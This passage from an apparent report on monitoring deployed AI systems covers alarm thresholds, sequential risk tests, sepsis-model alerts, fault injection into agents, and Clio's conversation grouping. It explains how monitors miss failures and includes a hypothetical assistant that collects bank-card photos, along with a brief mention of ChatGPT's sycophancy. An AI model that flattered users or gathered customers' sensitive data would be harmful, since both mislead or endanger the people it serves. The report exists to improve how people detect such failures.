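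On a normal day, the judge flags about 1,158 conversations, and chance typically moves that total by 34. A three-sigma limit would therefore be about 1,260 flags. If wrongful denials double, the expected total rises to 1,316, and the daily count crosses the limit on about 94% of days, even though three quarters of the flags are still false. This assumes the judge's error rates stay the same.

The advantage disappears when the failure is rarer. If wrongful denials rise from 20 a day to 40, the judge raises about 16 more flags a day, which is half the typical chance variation. The operator would have to add up about 36 days of flags before the increase reached three standard deviations.

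### How false alarms add up

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on 5% of normal days. An operator who runs one every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year. With three-sigma limits above and below the average, a metric that follows a bell curve gives a false alarm on 0.27% of days, or one day in about 370. (The refund assistant's chart does slightly worse, at one in 290, because small counts don't quite follow a bell curve.)

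One false alarm a year is easy to live with, but dashboards often have many metrics. With 200 independent ones,

200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms a day,

or about one every two days. If the metrics move together, the average stays the same, but the alarms come in bunches.

The operator would have to widen the limits to about 4.35 standard deviations to get only one false alarm a year from all 200 metrics. A fault that shifts one metric by three standard deviations would then trigger an alarm on 9% of days instead of 50%. For running many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dropping metrics that nobody would act on is simpler and does not reduce sensitivity to the faults that matter.

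### What zero observed failures shows

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no wrongful denials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%.

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.1%, so this assistant could still make 100 wrongful denials a day. If n cases contain no failures, the bound is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the tolerated 0.4% takes about 750 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.02% takes 15,000, or 750 hours of reading.

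The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%. The bound also applies only to the period and kind of traffic sampled. A clean sample provides almost no information about the most serious failures. If the assistant discloses another customer's address in two of a week's 700,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 has less than a 1% chance of including a case.

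### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

An ordinary 5% test is designed for one look at a sample whose size the analyst chose beforehand. Operators tend to look whenever new labels arrive and act on the first alarming result, so each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated data and a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data came in, the share of runs with at least one error quickly rose above 10%.

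Their own method tests whether a model's risk, meaning its average loss, has increased by more than a tolerated amount ε:

H₀: R_live ≤ R_before + ε, against H₁: R_live > R_before + ε.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The alarm goes off when a cautious lower bound on the live risk exceeds a cautious upper bound on the old risk by more than ε. If H₀ is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. The proof requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which builds on this method, uses the same alarm rule.

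One way to build such a bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, one labelled conversation at a time, that the refund assistant's failure rate is above 0.4%. Each wrongful denial doubles his money, and every other conversation costs him 0.4% of it. These odds are fair if the rate is exactly 0.4%, so at that rate or lower he can't expect to gain, and his chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The operator can check his winnings after every label and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the true rate is 0.8%, he typically reaches $20 after about 1,900 labelled conversations.

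Such tests also react slowly after a good period, because the gambler loses money during it. At a failure rate of 0.2%, he typically has about 7 cents left after 1,000 conversations, and has to win back his losses before he can make progress. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The probability of an eventual false alarm is then no longer limited to δ, but the average time until one is at least 1/δ steps. With a new gambler every day and an alarm at $1,000, that average is at least 1,000 days.

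In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on clean handwritten digits, gave it distorted ones, and set an alarm to go off if its error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person it looks like the least harmful distortion. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs. The model listed several possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers tolerated a five-point fall in how often the list contained the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently caused a larger fall. An alarm that went off at any change in the images would have gone off unnecessarily for the other distortions and the two thinner levels of fog.

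The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses or delays. In the simulations, the old error rate was estimated from 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, with an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm went off only once the lower bound on the live error rate exceeded the measured old rate by 7.5 points. An operator can reduce this margin by labelling more cases from before deployment.

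Later work has addressed delay and the need for labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a different change detector to the same problem. The more harmful the shift, the shorter the detector's expected delay. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) developed a version that uses no live labels, but its guarantee depends on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration, according to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

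### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, sells hospitals a model that updates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

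Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or two thirds of the total. Sepsis still occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, or one in 38, involved sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

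Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so its model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. Epic replied, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives. But the model already missed two thirds of the cases at the threshold the researchers tested, and a higher one would have missed more.

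Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But when the researchers set each health system's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most of the new version's alerts were still false.

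| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | False-positive rate | Share of alerted visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth than at Oregon, so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct even though its false-positive rate was a third of Oregon's. A hospital also can't copy another's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

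The apparent alert burden depends on the unit of observation. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at three Boston-area hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. They found six false alerts for every correct one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they repeatedly checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. The second figure is closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score triggers an alert.

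Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation, although it didn't make the remaining ones more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues tested a sepsis model with eight-hour muting, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then mutes the alerts closer to onset. The model hadn't been retrained on local patients, and the drop might be smaller for one that had. A hospital should still measure how many cases it misses with muting on.

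Alerts also have to come early enough to be useful. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study in which Epic's model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had suspected it and acted. In the four-system comparison, the second version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Hospitals often set thresholds to meet a target for one error rate. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tried thresholds that favoured catching cases, avoiding false alerts, or a balance of the two. The balanced threshold caught 82% of cases, and clinicians would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients on average to find one with sepsis. Whether that threshold is worth using depends on how burdensome an evaluation is and how much an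 early warning helps.

For single cases, the calculation is short. A flag is worth reviewing if

probability that the flag is correct × harm that a review can undo > cost of the review.

A wrongful refund denial costs the customer $40 on average, and a review can undo 90% of that, or $36. If a review costs $2, it pays off when the flag has more than a 2/36 = 5.6% chance of being correct. The judge's flags are correct 14% of the time, well above that threshold, so they are worth reviewing. If failures were a tenth as common, only 1.6% of flags would be correct, and reviewing them all would cost more than it saved.

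Suppose the judge gives each conversation a score, and the operator can choose among four thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flags a day | Harm undone | Cost of reviews | Net benefit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 95% | 5% | 5,180 | $6,840 | $10,360 | −$3,520 |
| Low | 80% | 1% | 1,158 | $5,760 | $2,316 | $3,444 |
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 320 | $4,320 | $640 | $3,680 |
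| Very high | 30% | 0.02% | 80 | $2,160 | $160 | $2,000 |

The high threshold is slightly better than the low one. The low threshold would add 838 flags, but only 40 of them (4.8%) would be correct, which is below the 5.6% needed to break even. If each denial did twice as much harm, the low threshold would be clearly better. The low threshold would also need more staff, since reading 320 flags in a day takes two reviewers and reading 1,158 takes seven.

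An operator setting an alarm on the failure rate has to weigh false alarms against delayed detection. Suppose the control chart uses 5,000 labelled conversations a day, and four times a year a fault raises the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.5%. Each day the fault goes undetected causes 300 extra wrongful denials, or $12,000 of harm. A false alarm costs $10,000, because the company moves refund requests to human staff while engineers investigate.

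| Alarm at | False alarms a year | Average days to detect a fault | Yearly cost of delay | Yearly cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 failures | 17.8 | 1.02 | $49,000 | $178,000 | $227,000 |
| 20 failures | 1.3 | 1.15 | $55,000 | $13,000 | $68,000 |
| 24 failures | 0.04 | 1.65 | $79,000 | $400 | $80,000 |

The limit of 20, which is also the three-sigma limit, is the cheapest here. If a false alarm cost $30,000, the limit of 24 would be cheaper. The company could also reduce the cost of false alarms by having an engineer check a sample of the failures before anyone moves the refund requests, and it could then set a lower limit. The estimates of harm and fault frequency are rough, but the company can at least use them to identify a limit that is far too strict or too lenient.

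### Alert fatigue and the prepared response

These calculations assume that somebody responds to every alarm, but Axelsson doubted that people would. Drawing on research in power stations, paper mills and other plants, he argued that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false, though he noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. The tolerable share of false alarms probably depends on the job. A reviewer of flagged conversations expects most of them to be harmless, but an engineer whose phone rings at 3 a.m. will soon stop hurrying if six calls in seven are false alarms. If people ignore half of the alarms, a monitor with 90% sensitivity in tests catches only 45% of failures in practice.

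Naveed and colleagues found that detecting and reporting problems is largely automated, while investigating and responding to them still depends heavily on people. Effective monitoring therefore also depends on clear responsibilities, escalation rules and the organisation's ability to act.

Every alarm needs a named owner, a deputy and a deadline for the first response. For the refund assistant, the engineer on call might have one hour to check whether the assistant, the judge or the refund policy has changed, and to read a sample of the new failures. If the fault looks real, or if nobody responds within the hour, the head of customer service moves refund requests to human staff. The operator should also decide in advance who can return requests to the assistant and what evidence they need. The owner then records whether the alarm was correct and how long the response took, so that the operator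 can use this information when next setting the threshold.

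## Testing the monitor on known failures

The refund assistant's alarm now has a limit, an owner and a deadline, but nobody has seen it go off during a real failure. The operator can find out whether it would by staging one. This gives the monitor the assay sensitivity that a drug trial gets from a treatment with a known effect. The test has four steps:

1. Collect known failure cases and harmless lookalikes, such as a rightful refusal on day 31 of a 30-day return period.
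2. Hold back about half of each from the people who write the judge's criteria and set the thresholds.
3. Feed the held-back cases in where the live system writes its logs, and follow them through the judge and the alarm rule to the person on call.
4. Record the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the delay for each type of failure and each severity grade.

The operator should hold back whole incidents for testing instead of random conversations. Fifty wrongful refusals from the same faulty update resemble each other, so a judge tuned on 25 of them will probably recognise the other 25. Once engineers have adjusted the judge in response to the test results, they need new cases for the next test.

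A team that hands its test conversations directly to the judge won't notice if the logging software drops long conversations or if the alarm goes to someone who has left the company. The time it takes to detect a failure also depends on every step from logging to alarm. Suppose a faulty update goes live at 9 a.m. and causes 200 extra wrongful refund denials a day. The logs reach the judge at midnight, the judge finishes at 4 a.m., and the engineer reads the alarm at 8 a.m. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the system has wrongly denied about 190 more refunds by then. The engineer shouldn't know about the test in advance, but somebody has to keep a list of the test cases so that the company can exclude them from its failure figures.

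### Where the cases come from

| Source | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | They really happened, with details nobody would have invented | There are few, and all of them are failures that somebody noticed |
| A faulty earlier version | It can produce hundreds of failures on current requests | They all come from one fault, and the operator must have kept the old model, instructions and policy |
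| Injected faults | The operator knows when and where each fault began, and how large it was | The system may cope with the fault, so that no failure follows |
| Constructed examples | They can cover grave failures that haven't happened yet | Authors tend to write clear-cut cases, which are easy to catch |

An agent can recover from an injected fault, so someone has to check the outcome of each run before counting it as a failure. Otherwise, a monitor would be penalised for raising no alarm on runs in which the agent had recovered. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests AI agents by changing the responses they get from their software tools. Five agent configurations each faced twelve types of fault, with ten runs per type. They passed about nine in ten runs with tool execution faults, but fewer than half of those with data quality faults. *AgentCheck* used an LLM judge to decide whether a fault had propagated,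 and treats the resulting rate of 52% as an upper limit because the judge may overreport propagation.

Some software also records where it inserted each fault. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay a model's response or raise an artificial network error at a chosen step, and it tags that step in the log. The tags make scoring easy, but the operator has to remove them before the monitor reads the log.

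### Reading the results

Suppose the operator tests the judge on 30 held-back wrongful refusals and it flags 27, or 90%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its true sensitivity is wide, from 74% to 97%. If it flagged 126 of 140, also 90%, the interval would narrow to between 84% and 94%. Both intervals assume that the cases are independent, which 30 rewordings of three incidents would not be.

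The total can also hide a weakness:

| Type of wrongful refusal | Severity | Flagged | 95% interval | Typical delay until a person reads the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the purchase date | Lowest | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 5 hours |
| Demands an unnecessary receipt | Middle | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 5 hours |
| Ignores a right under consumer law | Highest | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 30 hours |

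All three misses are in the most serious category. The judge also gives low scores to the cases it does flag in that category, so reviewers get to them last. Ten cases are too few to tell how bad the problem is, and the operator should collect more cases of this type before any other.

The results should report lookalikes separately. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 60 lookalikes, a false-positive rate of 20%, and 1% of ordinary harmless conversations. The 20% shows which distinctions the judge often gets wrong, but the operator needs the 1% to predict how many false flags reviewers will get each day.

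### Coverage

A test on logged conversations measures sensitivity only for conversations that reach the log. Suppose the refund assistant also works through a messaging app whose operator keeps the records, so the company's monitor sees only 60% of the traffic. If wrongful denials are equally common in both channels, the monitor catches

0.60 × 0.90 = 54%

of them. What matters is its coverage of failures, which can differ from its coverage of traffic. If 60% of the wrongful denials happened in the messaging app, the monitor would catch only 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%.

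Coverage also affects how strongly a lack of alarms counts as evidence against a failure. If the prior probability of failure is 10% and the false-positive rate is 5%, a week without alarms lowers the probability of failure to 1.2% when the monitor's sensitivity is 90%, but only to about 5% when it is 54%.

Gaps in coverage are common, so an operator should include some test cases that cross the boundaries between systems, such as a refund request that begins in the messaging app and continues on the website. The teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed all collected metrics throughout their systems, from the incoming data to the model's predictions, but gaps at the boundaries between systems made faults harder to detect. Naveed and colleagues divide AI systems into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps of an agent, the servers, and the business application that uses the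 output. None of their 94 sources covers all five, and only eight cover four. According to Anthropic, the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 arose where the program's context management met the API and the model's extended thinking.

### How large a fault has to be

Sensitivity also depends on the size of the fault. The operator's control chart signals when reviewers find at least 20 wrongful denials among a day's 5,000 labelled conversations. Its detection curve, which gives the probability of an alarm at each failure rate, runs through these points:

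| Failure rate | Expected wrongful denials in the sample | Alarm on a given day | Alarm within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (normal) | 10 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.25% | 12.5 | 3% | 20% |
| 0.3% | 15 | 12% | 61% |
| 0.4% | 20 | 53% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6% | 30 | 98% | over 99.9% |

An operator who tested the chart only with a tripled failure rate would report a 98% chance of detecting the problem each day, and might never learn that a 50% increase usually goes unnoticed for days.

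The figures in the table assume that reviewers recognise every wrongful denial. To check how often the alarm actually goes off, the operator can add wrongful denials to stored traffic from ordinary days until the failure rate is 0.5%, then have reviewers label samples from 30 such days. The alarm should go off on about 26 of them. If it goes off on only 15, some wrongful denials are being missed somewhere between the log and the alarm.

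Chauvin and colleagues plotted similar curves for three methods of detecting that a hosted model has changed. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open models, with changes from barely noticeable to drastic, and ran 1,000 comparisons of each copy with its original. In some copies, they deleted part of the weights, the numbers set by training. The smallest deletion that each method could detect with an AUROC of 0.9 was half the weights for Gao and colleagues' comparison of replies, a sixteenth for a 100-question algebra test, and a thousandth or less for tracking the probabilities of a reply's first word.

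Averaged over all the alterations, the algebra test had an AUROC of 0.88 and the first-word method 0.92, with widely overlapping uncertainty intervals. The smallest deletion each method can reliably detect differs by a factor of at least 64, which is barely visible in the averages. But Chauvin and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning method. All three methods had trouble with LoRA fine-tuning, a common form of extra training that takes little compute.

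### Faults injected into AI agents

The tests on altered images by Rabanser and colleagues and by Kore and colleagues were fault-injection studies of drift monitors. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into systems in which several AI agents work together. They used five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that helps recruiters. Each application did the same five tasks once without a fault and once with each of ten types of fault, which produced 25 clean runs and 250 faulty ones.

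A program compared every faulty run with the clean run of the same task to check whether the fault had left a trace. Some faults had not left a clear one. A 15-second delay in a tool's response lengthened the step by 15 seconds, but the same delay in a message between agents changed the measured time by between −3 and +26 seconds, because the time the agents take to do their own work also varies.

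The researchers then removed all signs of the injection and asked five language models to diagnose each log by ranking the most likely conditions. The table shows how often three of the models ranked the correct fault in their top three, out of 25 runs per fault type.

| Injected fault | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| A message between agents times out | 6 | 20 | 23 |
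| A tool responds 15 seconds late | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| A message between agents arrives late | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| An agent repeats the same call | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| An oversized response fills the model's context | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A tool returns altered content | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A guardrail passes a request it should block | 0 | 1 | 1 |
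| Clean run, recognised as clean | 1 | 24 | 22 |

A model that named three of the eleven conditions at random would include the right one in about 7 of 25 runs. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the five, did worse than chance on half of the fault types, and its first choice was correct in only 24.8% of faulty runs. The smallest model seems best at recognising an oversized response, with 8 correct out of 25, but it also named that fault in many unrelated runs and recognised only one clean run. The clean runs were needed to show that its score did not reflect skill.

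Zhang and colleagues also gave some of the models a clean run of the same task for comparison. This raised Qwen3-14B's success rate by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 points for slow tools. It lowered the rate for altered content by 5 to 15 points and didn't help with the bypassed guardrail. They explain that the guardrail also approves a harmless request in the clean run, so the two logs look alike. This seems to conflict with their own check, which required every forged approval to let through a request that broke the rules. If some of the requests were harmless, the injected fault changed nothing in those runs, and finding no failure was correct.

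The study measures whether a model can identify a fault, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong. The models had no examples, and the researchers did not test simple rules, which might do much better on some faults. For example, a rule that flags any tool call lasting ten seconds longer than usual would probably catch most of the slow tools. Even so, an operator who tested a monitor only with failing tools would conclude that it works almost perfectly, even though it might miss nearly every bypassed guardrail.

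### Back-testing a code reviewer

A back-test runs a monitor on the records of a past failure to see whether the monitor would have caught it. Anthropic did this with Code Review, its automated tool for finding bugs in software changes before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Introduces ‘Code Review’ to Catch Coding Mistakes Early*, several AI agents examine a change in parallel, cross-check their findings to remove false positives, and rank the rest by severity. Code Review checks code instead of live traffic, but back-testing it has the same strengths and weaknesses as back-testing a production monitor.

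After the complaints of spring 2026, Anthropic ran Code Review on the faulty code changes. The tool found the bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. In response, Anthropic gave Code Review access to additional repositories.

The test helped show what the reviewer lacked, but it is weak evidence about whether the reviewer will catch future bugs. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true sensitivity from 2.5% to 100%. The engineers also knew by then which repositories mattered, whereas a reviewer of next month's changes will need the right ones before anyone knows where the bug is. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the faulty change, so the back-test measured an improved reviewer rather than the one in use when the change was made.

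Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a broader back-test, which found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers and tests had already missed these bugs, so the figure estimates what the reviewer would add to existing checks, which is more useful than its sensitivity to bugs in general. Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it examined. If the reviewer had caught 10 of 30 bugs, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be about 19% to 51%.

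Neither account gives the number of harmless changes that the reviewer flagged. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* also omits this number for its success stories. In one, the reviewer caught a change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer who wrote the change admitted they would have missed the problem. A reviewer that flagged every change would also have caught it, so the story doesn't show that the reviewer can tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

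### How often anyone tests a monitor

Published evaluations of monitors that companies really use are scarce. Naveed and colleagues started with 7,186 search results and ended with 94 sources on monitoring AI systems in production. Sixteen of these report practitioners' experiences. The other 78 present a monitoring method or tool, and they offer the following evidence that it works:

| Evidence | Academic publications | Vendor websites, preprints and other sources | Total |
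|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline data or a controlled user study | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Of the 24 academic publications, 21 report an evaluation, a much higher share than among the sources overall. Most of the sources without an evaluation are product websites, which tend to advertise how many customers a tool has. One vendor reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, but that figure doesn't show how many failures it missed.

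Some existing evaluations of monitors are indirect. If a company retrains its model after an alarm and accuracy improves, that suggests the alarm was useful, but unlike a detection rate, it doesn't show how many other declines the monitor missed. The monitors often use indirect measures too. Many sources track changes in inputs or predictions, but only two monitor concept drift.

The evidence is thinnest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 are from outside the academic literature and 33 are tool websites. Naveed and colleagues conclude that the reliability of LLM judges across models, domains and changing conditions is weakly tested. They recommend trying monitors on past incidents or injected faults before deployment, and list systematic testing of monitors as an unsolved problem.

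These proportions are affected by the review's selection rules, which excluded methods that had no real-world deployment and that practitioners had neither developed nor used. A study with only benchmark results, like that of Zhang and colleagues, would probably not qualify. The figure of 45 out of 78 therefore describes monitoring tools offered for production, not monitoring research as a whole. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by the same group (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), was not limited to production and drew 100 of its 136 sources from the formal literature.

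The 2026 review also did not grade the quality of its sources or verify their claims. Two reviewers each extracted data from half of the sources and did not calculate how well they agreed. The Google search was limited to the first 200 results, and the review excluded vendors whose terms restrict research use. Vendors may also have tested their products without publishing the results, so the review shows only how little evidence buyers can see.

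### From known failures to new ones

A monitor that does well on known failures may still miss the next one if it looks different. Known cases are often easier than future ones. Somebody has already noticed the past incidents, and engineers may have built the monitor with them in mind. Constructed examples contain only failures that people could imagine. The results for AI agents support this concern, because success with one type of fault barely predicted success with another.

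But known cases can also be harder than future ones. The bugs in Anthropic's broader back-test had escaped every earlier check, so a reviewer might catch more than a third of ordinary new bugs. Whether a test overstates or understates a monitor's performance depends on how the operator chose the cases.

The operator can partly test how well the monitor copes with new failures by withholding an entire type. It could tune the judge only on misread dates and unnecessary receipts, for example, and then test it on refusals that ignore consumer law. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the familiar types but only 20% of the withheld one. If half of future failures belong to familiar types and the judge does as badly on the rest as on the withheld type, it will catch

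0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%.

With coverage of 60%, the 55% falls to 33%. The share of failures that are unfamiliar (half) and the judge's sensitivity to them (20%) are both uncertain. Without the test on the withheld type, the operator would know only that the judge's overall sensitivity lies between 45%, if it catches none of the unfamiliar failures, and 95%, if it catches all of them. Even 55% may be too optimistic, because the withheld type is still one that somebody thought of.

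A pass therefore supports the limited claim that this version of the monitor detects failures of the tested types and sizes, in the traffic it covers, at a rate probably no lower than the bottom of the interval. With that rate, the operator can judge how strongly the absence of an alarm suggests that the specified failures are not occurring. A pass also shows that the logging, the judge and the alarm work together, as they must to detect any future failure.

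Failing the test is more conclusive than passing it. If the judge flags only 1 of 25 refusals that ignore consumer law, its true sensitivity to such cases is almost certainly below 25%, and a lack of alarms is almost no evidence that they aren't happening. This result counts against the monitor even if future cases differ, because it has missed cases that the operator already knows about. A single missed conversation proves only that the judge isn't perfect, but an alarm that never reaches the engineer is a fault that needs repair at once.

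A test result applies only to the setup that was tested, so the operator should repeat the test after any change to the assistant, the judge, the logs, the refund policy or the on-call list. It should add every real failure that the monitor missed to the collection, and rerun the old cases along with the new ones. Suppose the judge now flags 24 of the original 30 cases instead of 27, and the only difference is three new misses. Chance is still a reasonable explanation, because if gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would be losses one time in eight. Hosted models add to this variation. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro a second time on the same logs, its first choice changed in 48% of them, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. Running each case several times helps to distinguish a judge that has got worse from one that is inconsistent.

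Between full tests, the operator can send one known wrongful refusal through the whole monitoring path every day. A judge with 90% sensitivity has a one in a thousand chance of missing three in a row, so after three consecutive misses the operator should look for a broken part, even if nothing on the dashboard has changed.

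## Finding failures that nobody specified

Suppose an update makes the refund assistant ask some customers for a photo of their bank card, supposedly to speed up the payment. Fifty customers a day send one, get their refund and thank the assistant. The photos accumulate in a chat log that dozens of employees can open. The monitor for wrongful denials correctly raises no alarm, because none of these customers was denied a refund.

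With cases like this in mind, critics of fixed target lists argue that people can list only the failures they have suffered or imagined, while a system that answers any question in any language can fail in far more ways. The operator has also taken precautions against the failures on its list, so the worst surprise will probably come from outside it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) make this argument about pre-release tests in *Clio*. Rao and colleagues count unforeseen outputs and unexpected consequences among the main reasons to monitor. Recent history supports the critics, since it was mostly users who exposed both ChatGPT's sycophancy and the faults in Claude.

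The critics add that a list can make people less observant. A reviewer who has three minutes to decide whether a refusal was wrongful will concentrate on the refund policy and may miss the request for a card photo. A manager whose listed metrics all look normal has less reason to take an odd complaint seriously. The critics argue that an operator that puts all its effort into a few well-tested monitors gets precise answers about the failures it already understood. They think it would do better to examine what the system does without deciding in advance what to look for.

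As critics point out, a list can't cover every failure. Searching without one also requires a method, and each method misses certain kinds of failure.

### Five ways to search without a list

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Complaints, comments, social media posts | Accounts of particular bad experiences | Failures that users don't notice, don't mind or don't report |
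| Expert reading | A random sample of conversations | Confirmed examples, with an explanation | Rare failures, and any that the experts don't recognise |
| Incident databases | Reports of failures at other organisations | Types of failure to look for | Failures nobody published, and how common any of them are here |
| Anomaly detection | Numbers that describe each conversation or day | A list of unusual cases | Failures that look ordinary |
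| Automated grouping | Summaries of many conversations | Named groups and their sizes | Rare failures, and details that the summaries leave out |

User reports would be slow to reveal the card photos, because the customers are satisfied. A data protection expert would recognise the problem immediately, but would have to come across it first. The assistant asks for a card photo in 0.05% of conversations, so someone who reads 200 random conversations a week has about a 10% chance each week of seeing a case.

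An incident database might contain a similar case from another company, if that company published it. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues repeatedly asked for more guidance on incident monitoring, and their report lists the lack of shared incident information among the obstacles to every kind of monitoring. Anomaly detection might work well here if the operator happens to track how many pictures customers send.

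### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", is Anthropic's system for automated grouping. It processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. It extracts "facets" of each conversation. A program counts simple ones, such as the number of messages, and a language model summarises others, such as what the user wants.
2. It turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups of near neighbours.
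3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. A model arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by language, growth or other facets.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations, a full day's traffic for the refund assistant, at $48.81.

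Four measures protect privacy. The model leaves private details out of the summaries, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, the model leaves private details out of the group descriptions, and an automated check removes any description that still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The automated check classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

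To test the grouping, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad subjects. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set covering 18 harmful subjects, it got 84% right. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the model's tendency to avoid such material, which also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations. In a manual check of real conversations, 96% of 200 summaries were accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there.

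These figures tell us more about how well Clio sorts conversations than about how well it discovers subjects. For the 94% result, the researchers gave Clio the list of 20 subjects and had it match its groups to them. Each subject made up 5% of the data on average, a hundred times the share of conversations with a card request. Without the list, the groups were mostly sensible, but many questions about geopolitics went into a group about explaining complex topics and fixing technical problems.

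### What Clio found

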